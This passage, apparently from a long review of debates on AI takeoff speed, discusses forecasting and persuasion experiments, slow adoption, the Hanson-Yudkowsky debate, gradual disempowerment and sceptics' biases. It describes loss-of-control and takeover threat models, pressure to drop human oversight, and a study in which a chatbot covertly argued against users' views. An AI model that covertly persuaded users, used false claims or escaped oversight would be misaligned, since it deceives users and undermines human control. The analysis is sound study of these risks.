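Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. On this view, AI is another such tool, and it is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who use it.

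Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They see a danger in two steps, in which capable systems first gain power and people then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from gaining power, by restricting what they can access, monitoring what they do and building in automatic shut-offs.

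This argument is better than Chollet's about people with high IQs because it doesn't require intelligence to have a limit. But the comparison with our ancestors overlooks that an AI, unlike a spear or a bow, can use other tools, so better tools could increase its power as well as ours. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like this. In many tasks, they think, chance makes some error unavoidable for anyone, and people already come close to that limit.

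They made this testable with two predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the wording is not fully precise about how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

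### Forecasting against professionals

When the essay appeared, AI was clearly worse than good human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of professionals with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
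|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

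Other contests also show AI close to the best people. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that on 20 August, shortly before Metaculus's summer cup ended, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in this comparison dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new forecasts. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams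 answered the same questions in the same season.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, treats both predictions as already refuted or about to be. This is premature for forecasting, because matching people isn't meaningfully outperforming them. But the bots closed almost the whole gap with people in about a year, and the important question now is whether they will stop at the human level.

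If people are already near the limit of how accurately events can be forecast, AI systems should stop there too. Some evidence suggests that they are. On many of its questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the same event. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten those prices. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. We would expect markets, AI systems and experts to tie in this way near a limit. But a market price already combines the judgement of many skilled people, and an entrant can tie with it by copying it, so the tie does not rule out a better forecaster.

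Forecasts about AI suggest that people are sometimes far from the limit of what can be predicted. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved in July 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one within months. Alexander says that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests more than bad luck. AI systems used for forecasting made the same mistake, so they have no lead over people in predicting AI progress.

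Anyone who wants power also needs to forecast what a particular action would cause. Alexander explains that a correct answer to an "if" question can still mislead. It may be true that the economy will do badly if the opposition wins the next election, but perhaps only because a bad economy would help the opposition win. Someone deciding whether to help the opposition needs to know what its victory would cause. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at "if" questions, and no study has measured how well it predicts the effects of actions. The contests have therefore tested how well AI predicts events as an observer, which isn't enough to show that it could steer them.

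### Arguing with champions

AI has clearly out-persuaded trained people, though at a different task from the one in the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

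The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, long preparation. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI beat every group:

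| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. It answered with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead vanished, and it did exactly as well as debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it argued. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The AI was more persuasive when it made more claims, and false claims worked about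 as well as true ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor named speed as an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant in most areas. It matters a lot in written argument, so the result counts against their view that people are close to the limit at persuasion, at least by text. The result is weaker evidence that AI understands people better than a good debater does, because AI's advantage disappeared at human speed.

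The fourth experiment measured what people did. Eighteen canvassers and an AI each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this kind of evidence. They discussed an earlier experiment in which an AI asked people to give up a £20 bonus, and pointed out that people often donate to charity of their own accord. So such a test is weak evidence of whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous. This objection is fair, and it applies even more strongly when people stand to lose at most a pound.

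The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new bonus. An AI that needed public support for years would have to keep talking to the public, though fading would hardly matter if it needed only a single signature.

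### Eight weeks of covert argument

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that people were using for other purposes. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

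In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

The researchers then treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes in an imaginary referendum. The one open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. On a more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, the covert argument had a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

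One reason the covert argument had less effect than the open conversation is that four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to help bring it up. But by the researchers' figures, this accounts for only about a factor of two. Among people who did see the covert argument, the effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because passing remarks are less persuasive. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

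Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. An AI company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more openly, and this would be easier to catch. However, the company might do better by training a model specially for persuasion, which Velez and colleagues did not try, and even a one-point shift can decide a close election.

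Together the experiments suggest that AI argues better than people do when somebody is willing to listen, but has no special ability to make them listen. Most people rarely discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and only about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation on how to vote. By contrast, a minister or company director who asks an AI for advice every day raises the subject, expects a long answer and wants to know what the AI recommends.

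Neither experiment tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, so this half of the prediction remains open. Participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer, and researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves. Fraudsters persuade people to hand over their savings, usually by deceiving them about what is in their interest, but the experiments don't compare AI with a skilled fraudster. Even if the prediction is right, it may offer only limited protection, because people would do much of what an AI needed if they were paid.

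### From the first power station to the production line

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that useful inventions take a long time to change the world. Someone has to turn a new method into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to change before the benefits spread. These steps take time even when software reaches everyone on the same day.

Their main example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity did little to raise measured productivity. In older factories a single steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when firms gave machines their own motors and rearranged whole buildings around the production line. This also required new ways of hiring,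 training and managing workers, which firms had to discover by trial and error.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They later connected this to self-improvement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them just by improving itself.

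Early figures on use fit this account. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. AI has improved enormously since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its current use. Productivity statistics can also miss a lot, because a proof of a famous theorem adds almost nothing to national income, and firms that are still reorganising may see the benefits only later.

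In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen explains why he expects the benefits to keep arriving slowly. Slow-changing sectors such as government and education make up much of the economy, and their share grows as other sectors become more efficient. Economists call this the cost disease. Suppose half of all workers produce goods and the other half provide services, and people always want the two in equal amounts. If AI makes the goods workers ten times as productive and does nothing for services, about nine-tenths of all workers will end up in services, and total output will rise only 1.8-fold. Even if goods workers became infinitely productive, total output would at most double.

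Cowen's other main reason is that human bottlenecks, such as the approval of new drugs, matter more as AI improves. He has guessed that AI might add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would have been without AI, which is a big change for a single technology but far short of explosive growth.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to such arguments, says that even the strongest of them cast doubt only on the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They also concern the economy as a whole, but an AI might gain a great deal of power in a few places long before the average factory or university adapted.

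### Competition to hand over decisions

The quickest organisations can move much faster than the average. In 2026, OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in hours worked within a few months. The company didn't have to rebuild a factory first, because its staff already worked on computers. Firms designed around AI could also displace older ones, and the older firms' slowness would then not protect anyone.

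If some organisations let AI act without human approval, competition could push others to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person has to approve everything an AI does, the person tends to approve actions without properly checking them, or the organisation loses to a less careful rival. They think audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs can keep people in control without the delay of approving every action, and that careless companies lose out in the market. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

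Markets are much less likely to punish a company for relying on an AI that makes good decisions than for a car crash, which everyone can see. If the AI's recommendations usually turned out better than the managers' own, overruling it would start to look irresponsible. People could gradually lose control in this way without an intelligence explosion.

Regulation can also arrive late. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite this as successful regulation, but the new rules came only after traders had let machines make their decisions and a crash had occurred.

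The argument is weaker still between states, since no regulator has authority over them. An army that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and the competition works differently. This is the largest gap in their case. The slow adoption of AI in hospitals and courts is poor evidence of how quickly a government would adopt it if it feared losing a war.

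So far, organisations seem more willing to delegate tasks to AI than judgement. OpenAI's researchers, for example, still often had to step in and left little of the high-level planning to agents. This may be because the agents aren't yet good enough, in which case this pattern could change quickly.

Institutions sometimes adopt software before it is good enough. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the tool had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to explain why hospitals are right to be cautious, but it also supports their distinction between intelligence and power in a less reassuring way. The software needed very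 little intelligence to influence decisions about seriously ill patients, because hospitals had installed it.

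## The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on whether one AI could outrun the rest

Organisations that compete to hand over decisions would give power to many AIs at once, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would belong to only one AI or group. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether anyone could gain such an advantage. MIRI later collected their long series of blog posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.

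Hanson agrees that change could be fast. He thinks growth jumped to a much higher rate with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that after the next jump the economy could double every week to every month. He expected that jump to come from emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. Yudkowsky said that most critics disputed that an AI's rise would be fast, while Hanson disputed that it would be local, meaning confined to one project. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at under 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

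### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. The company would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

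Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools, such as the computer mouse, couldn't improve themselves. Computers gave Engelbart's team perhaps a 10% advantage at some tasks, and people still had to do everything else, so each gain led to a smaller one. If every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the outcome might have been different. This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also means that no past company resembles the project Yudkowsky has in mind, so he can't point to one that succeeded.

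Hanson thought the size of a lead depends largely on how easily others can copy it. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked and people increasingly shared standards. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. New York works well because people got many details right, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a far better city. He thought minds were also too complicated to redesign all at once.

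### What chimpanzees could not copy

Yudkowsky's main example of a local leap is the human brain. He wrote an imaginary argument, set before civilisation, about what early humans might achieve. A sceptic in it argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with these humans, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. But chimpanzees gained nothing from the human rise. Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors, and that this series of improvements never started in the chimpanzees' ancestors.

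Hanson replied that useful genes rarely cross between species, so early humans could not pass their improvements to chimpanzees. Ideas spread between people, which has limited how much anyone gains from having them first. He asked what would stop ideas from spreading between AI projects too.

Yudkowsky thought that differences in design would stop AIs from trading knowledge and improvements. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would store what it learned in its own form, and neither could easily use the other's. It would usually be simpler for each AI to learn everything for itself. An AI that improved its own code would have even more trouble selling the improvement to an AI written in different code.

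He also argued that self-improvement would break with history, because an AI that rewrote itself would also improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. Evolution produced cats without cats changing how evolution works, and scientists have transformed the world with much the same brains as the first farmers had.

Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942. Each splitting uranium atom caused 1.0006 further splits on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Cunningham and colleagues look for the same kind of threshold in AI research. A project that crossed it first could pull away from rivals that had been almost level.

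Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against past growth. If changes to whatever does the improving matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. But Hanson found that the three jumps were of similar size. This is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's ranking of past events, but a weak test of his prediction about AI, because none of the three jumps involved a mind that could rewrite itself.

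The two accounts could also describe different stages. In Burtsev's example, two companies sustain acceleration together although neither could do so alone. This would resemble what Hanson expected, with the whole field speeding up and each company depending on the other's ideas. Later, one company's own loop might become strong enough to sustain acceleration without its rival.

### Stores of knowledge and general methods

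Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what an AI would need. Both drew lessons from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb and its rules for revising them. It became champion at a war game and then stopped finding improvements. Lenat concluded that AI learns slowly because it knows little, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

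Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible and admired Cyc's size. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had lacked insight, the kind of general idea that makes many problems easier, as calculus did in physics. He dismissed almost everything in Cyc as "fake knowledge", because the program could repeat statements about the world without knowing anything about it.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the kind of AI that developers later built. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, trained first on huge amounts of text and then on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method would beat a store of hand-written facts. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and language models come close to refuting him.

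But text already contains much of what people know, so it isn't quite raw data. In the same exchange, Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of this human heritage, and that turned out to be a good description of how language models learn. He had also suggested that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to develop first.

Yudkowsky was wrong about how much understanding the builders would need. He recalled telling someone that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, because he thought hoping for intelligence from a machine that nobody understood was a bad habit. Companies went on to make rapid progress by training models with fairly general methods and ever more computing power, while understanding only part of how the models worked. If AI had depended on a few deep insights, a small team might have found them first. Yudkowsky has since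 acknowledged that such systems scaled and generalised much earlier than he had argued to Hanson that they would.

His argument about the apple is also much weaker now. Two models with different designs can't simply exchange their internal numbers, but both can read and write English, so a developer can train one model on text that the other has written.

### How the race has gone so far

Hanson's view of rivalry has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In late 2026 several companies are within months of one another, and the best open models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind them. Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis soon after OpenAI did, and both companies proved VP ≠ VNP. Such close results would be unlikely if one company were already far ahead.

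However, Hanson's account involves many parties, and only a handful of organisations can pay for the largest training runs. Hanson himself lists unequal resources, and early wins that make later ones easier, among the things that widen a lead. Leaks could also become rarer. Anthropic removed details from METR's report because they could help other developers move faster. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so public rankings may hide a lead.

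Yudkowsky wrote in advance what would count against his view. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers, rather than the AI itself, would smoothly improve an AI to average human ability. He said this would be "a hit against me to some degree", and it is roughly what happened. He also ruled out that programmers would push an AI past the level of very clever people and that it would then keep improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion.

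There isn't yet enough evidence to settle that second prediction. AI has solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but people at AI companies still do much of the high-level planning, and nobody knows whether the self-improvement loop has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Years of close competition are only weak evidence about what would happen above that threshold, because a nuclear reactor just below its own threshold also looks stable.

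Later in the dispute, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual rise. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reasons that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be dramatic, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

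*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that AI has often spent little time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. In Go, AI took about a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Weaker programs did come first, as Christiano would predict, but people and machines were evenly matched for only a very short time.

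### Three months at different speeds

As Loosemore's comparison of fast and slow self-improvement showed, the same lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI's ability doubles at a steady rate, and a rival follows the same path some time later, then

*leader's ability ÷ rival's ability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)*

For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
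|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 times |
| 1 year | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

Suppose two companies' AIs double in ability every six months until they can take over AI research, and every month after that. One company is three months ahead. Before either reaches that point, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. By the time the rival reaches it, the leader's AI is eight times as capable, even though the lead is still three months.

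Yudkowsky gave a more extreme example, though he didn't expect it to happen. If emulated researchers ran at 10,000 times human speed, they would do about a year of thinking in 50 minutes. A project less than an hour ahead of a rival could then be ahead by a year's work.

These examples assume that the delay stays the same as progress speeds up. In the example of the two companies, research becomes six times as fast. If copying also became six times as fast, the rival's delay would shrink to about two weeks, and the leader's AI would again be only 1.4 times as capable. AI could help a rival reproduce a published method, but it could do less to shorten a wait for chips or a long training run. Such waits would also slow the leader and, if Ord is right that development cycles can't shrink indefinitely, limit how many generations of AI it could develop during a three-month lead.

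An AI eight times as capable doesn't necessarily give its owner eight times as much power. Hanson granted that a group could become enormously rich if it alone made the last breakthrough needed for emulations. But he expected such a group to behave like other successful companies, which seldom use their gains to hurt those they have beaten. He warned that treating a new technology as a total war could start one.

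Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that a company would be left to make that choice. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would nationalise the company. This weakens Hanson's reassurance, because property law restrains companies much better than it restrains states. A government that expected a rival to catch up within months would also have a reason to use its lead quickly.

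### Many AIs and no winner

Even if no AI outran the others, people could still lose control to all of them together. Hanson's preferred scenario comes close to this. Emulations do most of the work for wages little higher than the cost of running them, while people live on the capital they own. Hanson thought emulations would not exterminate people, mainly because that would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. Shulman objected that the power to seize property often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal ownership.

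Yudkowsky argued that people would be left behind even if AIs freely traded their improvements. AIs could install a better algorithm, but human brains couldn't, so he compared humanity to a country in which nobody can invest. Economists usually expect less productive people to find work anyway, because the more productive can't do everything themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this fails when dealing with someone is more trouble than their work is worth. A very fast AI might have to spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to a person, who would then probably get it wrong.

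Yudkowsky's later case doesn't require one project to get far ahead of the others. Its main points, as Bensinger and colleagues list them, concern how capable AIs will become and what goals they will have.

Smith expects far superhuman AI with or without an intelligence explosion. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether developers should slow down to prevent an explosion. His doubts about that focus apply equally to whether there would be one superhuman AI or many, because people would have to live among far more capable systems either way.

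*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) describes how Smith's pet rabbit bit his finger by accident. He writes that he would be dead if it had been a tiger. The comparison is apt because a much stronger creature can do great harm without meaning to.

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area could then weaken people's influence in others. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, might change the law to suit them, and voters with less economic power would find it harder to object. Kulveit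 and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent, even if no single step looked like a takeover.

Critics can reply that institutions will still need people. In a post about the automation of AI research, Narayanan predicts that AI will do whatever people can specify as a task, while people do the essential work in between, which is harder to define. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. He welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control, as long as they oversee the process at enough points. But he warns that fully automated self-improvement could break this balance, and suggests regulating that directly instead of limiting computing power.

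Narayanan's answer is convincing as long as AI can't do the work in between. Even then, an AI company might need only a few hundred people for oversight, so the millions whose work AI had replaced would have little bargaining power. Hanson relies on rivals to keep any one AI from winning, but once human oversight slows a company down, those same rivals put it under pressure to drop that oversight.

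## The charge that sceptics assume humans must stay on top

People have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for as long as they have existed. Some proponents suspect that sceptics doubt because they assume, or hope, that this will never change, and not because of evidence about chips, drug trials and institutions.

### Turing's two explanations of doubt

Alan Turing described this motive in the paper that proposed the Turing test (Turing, 1950), where he answered a series of objections to thinking machines. He named one of them "Heads in the Sand". This is the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't think. Turing thought people seldom say this openly, but that it affects most who consider the question. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best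 if they were necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their "commanding position". He expected intellectuals to feel this strongly, since they value the power of thinking more than others do. He didn't think the objection needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing explains doubt without appealing to a wish for humans to stay on top. He says people have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and useful for only one purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that, much as most English children decide that everybody speaks English. We would expect people who have generalised from too few kinds of machine to change their minds when they meet a better one, and people who are protecting their pride to look for a new reason to doubt.

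The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin thought they saw wounded pride in people's reactions when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. As Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, Santoro noticed that people "often seemed defensive" and kept bringing up what AI couldn't yet do. Monin adds that people dismissed each new advance as mimicry and pattern matching, even though humans also learn by imitation.

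These accusations concern whether machines can think or equal people. Most serious sceptics in 2026 accept that machines can, so a charge against these sceptics has to be about how far and how fast AI will surpass people.

### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky attributes the assumption that humans must stay on top to a failure of imagination more than to a wish. He argues that people deal only with other people, so their scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and extends far beyond them. Einstein and the village idiot are close together on it because their brains have the same parts and differ at most by minor adjustments. If this is right, an AI that reached the village idiot's level might pass Einstein soon afterwards.

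The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right", which left Yudkowsky speechless. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had learned about Jupiter Brains, imaginary planet-sized computers, when he was twelve. He admits that generalising from fictional evidence is a fallacy, but suspects that science fiction still helps people to imagine a world that humans don't dominate.

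In the comment thread *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, one reader of the post suggests another explanation, that Hofstadter wanted the line to end at the last point that represents something real. Another reader points out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the distance from a mouse to Einstein is also tiny if we measure it by brain design. This is a serious problem for the diagram, because a mouse can't do any physics, which shows that similarity of design is a poor measure of similarity in ability. However, the example also helps Yudkowsky, since it suggests that fairly small changes to a design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do.

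Recent progress in mathematics fits his picture well. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Sixteen months later, as Williams notes, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the gap between a talented teenager and the best mathematicians were as wide as it looks to people, AI should have taken much longer to cross it.

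Other abilities have followed different paths. AI forecasters caught up with professionals in about a year but haven't clearly overtaken them, and models still judge philosophical arguments worse than people do. An AI can be far to the right of Einstein at one task and to the left of an ordinary person at another, which a single line can't show. The diagram is a good reason not to assume that the human range is wide, but it doesn't show how quickly AI will cross that range in the skills that matter most for self-improvement.

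### What people value after reading about AI

The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 people to test whether news of AI changes how people think about themselves. They began with 20 human traits. Ten seemed to be shared by AI, such as using language and logic, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared traits and a large one on the others.

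In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human traits higher ratings. In a later study, just mentioning that AI was improving produced this effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to decide that logic and language mattered less now that machines had them. In their summary, they explain that people placed more value on what machines lacked, but didn't value logic and language any less.

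In a later study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) told some participants that robots such as ChatGPT had become very good at thinking and acting, told others that robots were still poor at both, and gave a third group nothing to read. All 240 participants then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those told that robots were capable, 5.20 among those told that robots were poor, and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The difference between 4.65 and 5.01 is 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium.

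In a second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots also agreed more strongly that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring (5.10 versus 4.09 on a seven-point scale). Xu and colleagues conclude that people protect their sense of being distinct by deciding that thinking and acting matter less. But their question makes this hard to establish, because someone who has just read that robots plan well could reasonably move planning towards the robot end of the answer scale without thinking it any less important in people. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, which may be why they found no such drop.

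Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after participants saw a language model's answers, they rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly, but thought these abilities were less uniquely human. We would hardly expect this if people always defended human uniqueness when they felt threatened.

None of these experiments measured how fast people expected AI to improve or whether they thought it would take control. Someone can consider love the most human trait and still expect superintelligence next year. The people who read about AI's progress in Santoro and Monin's study responded by valuing other traits more, which is easier to explain if they believed in that progress.

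### Art with a machine's name on it

Experiments on art come closer to the charge, because participants judge the quality of a machine's work. Researchers show people the same picture and tell them that either a person or an AI made it. Kobe Millet and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the AI label made people see a work as less creative and feel less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative.

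Many others have repeated the test, and De Rooij (2025) combined their results in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*. The label had a small negative effect across 27 studies of emotion and liking, and a moderate one across 26 studies of meaning, which includes judgements of skill and profundity. In six studies, it even had a small effect on how people saw basic features such as colour.

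The bias was weaker among younger people. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Bias against AI art is so deep*, de Rooij compared the bias to the early hostility to photography and suggested that it might also pass. De Rooij thinks many of the experiments exaggerated the effect by presenting AI as an artist working alone, since artists mostly use AI as a tool.

Writing shows a similar pattern, and there is less sign that it will soon fade. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. Several methods that earlier research had suggested for reducing this bias failed to remove it.

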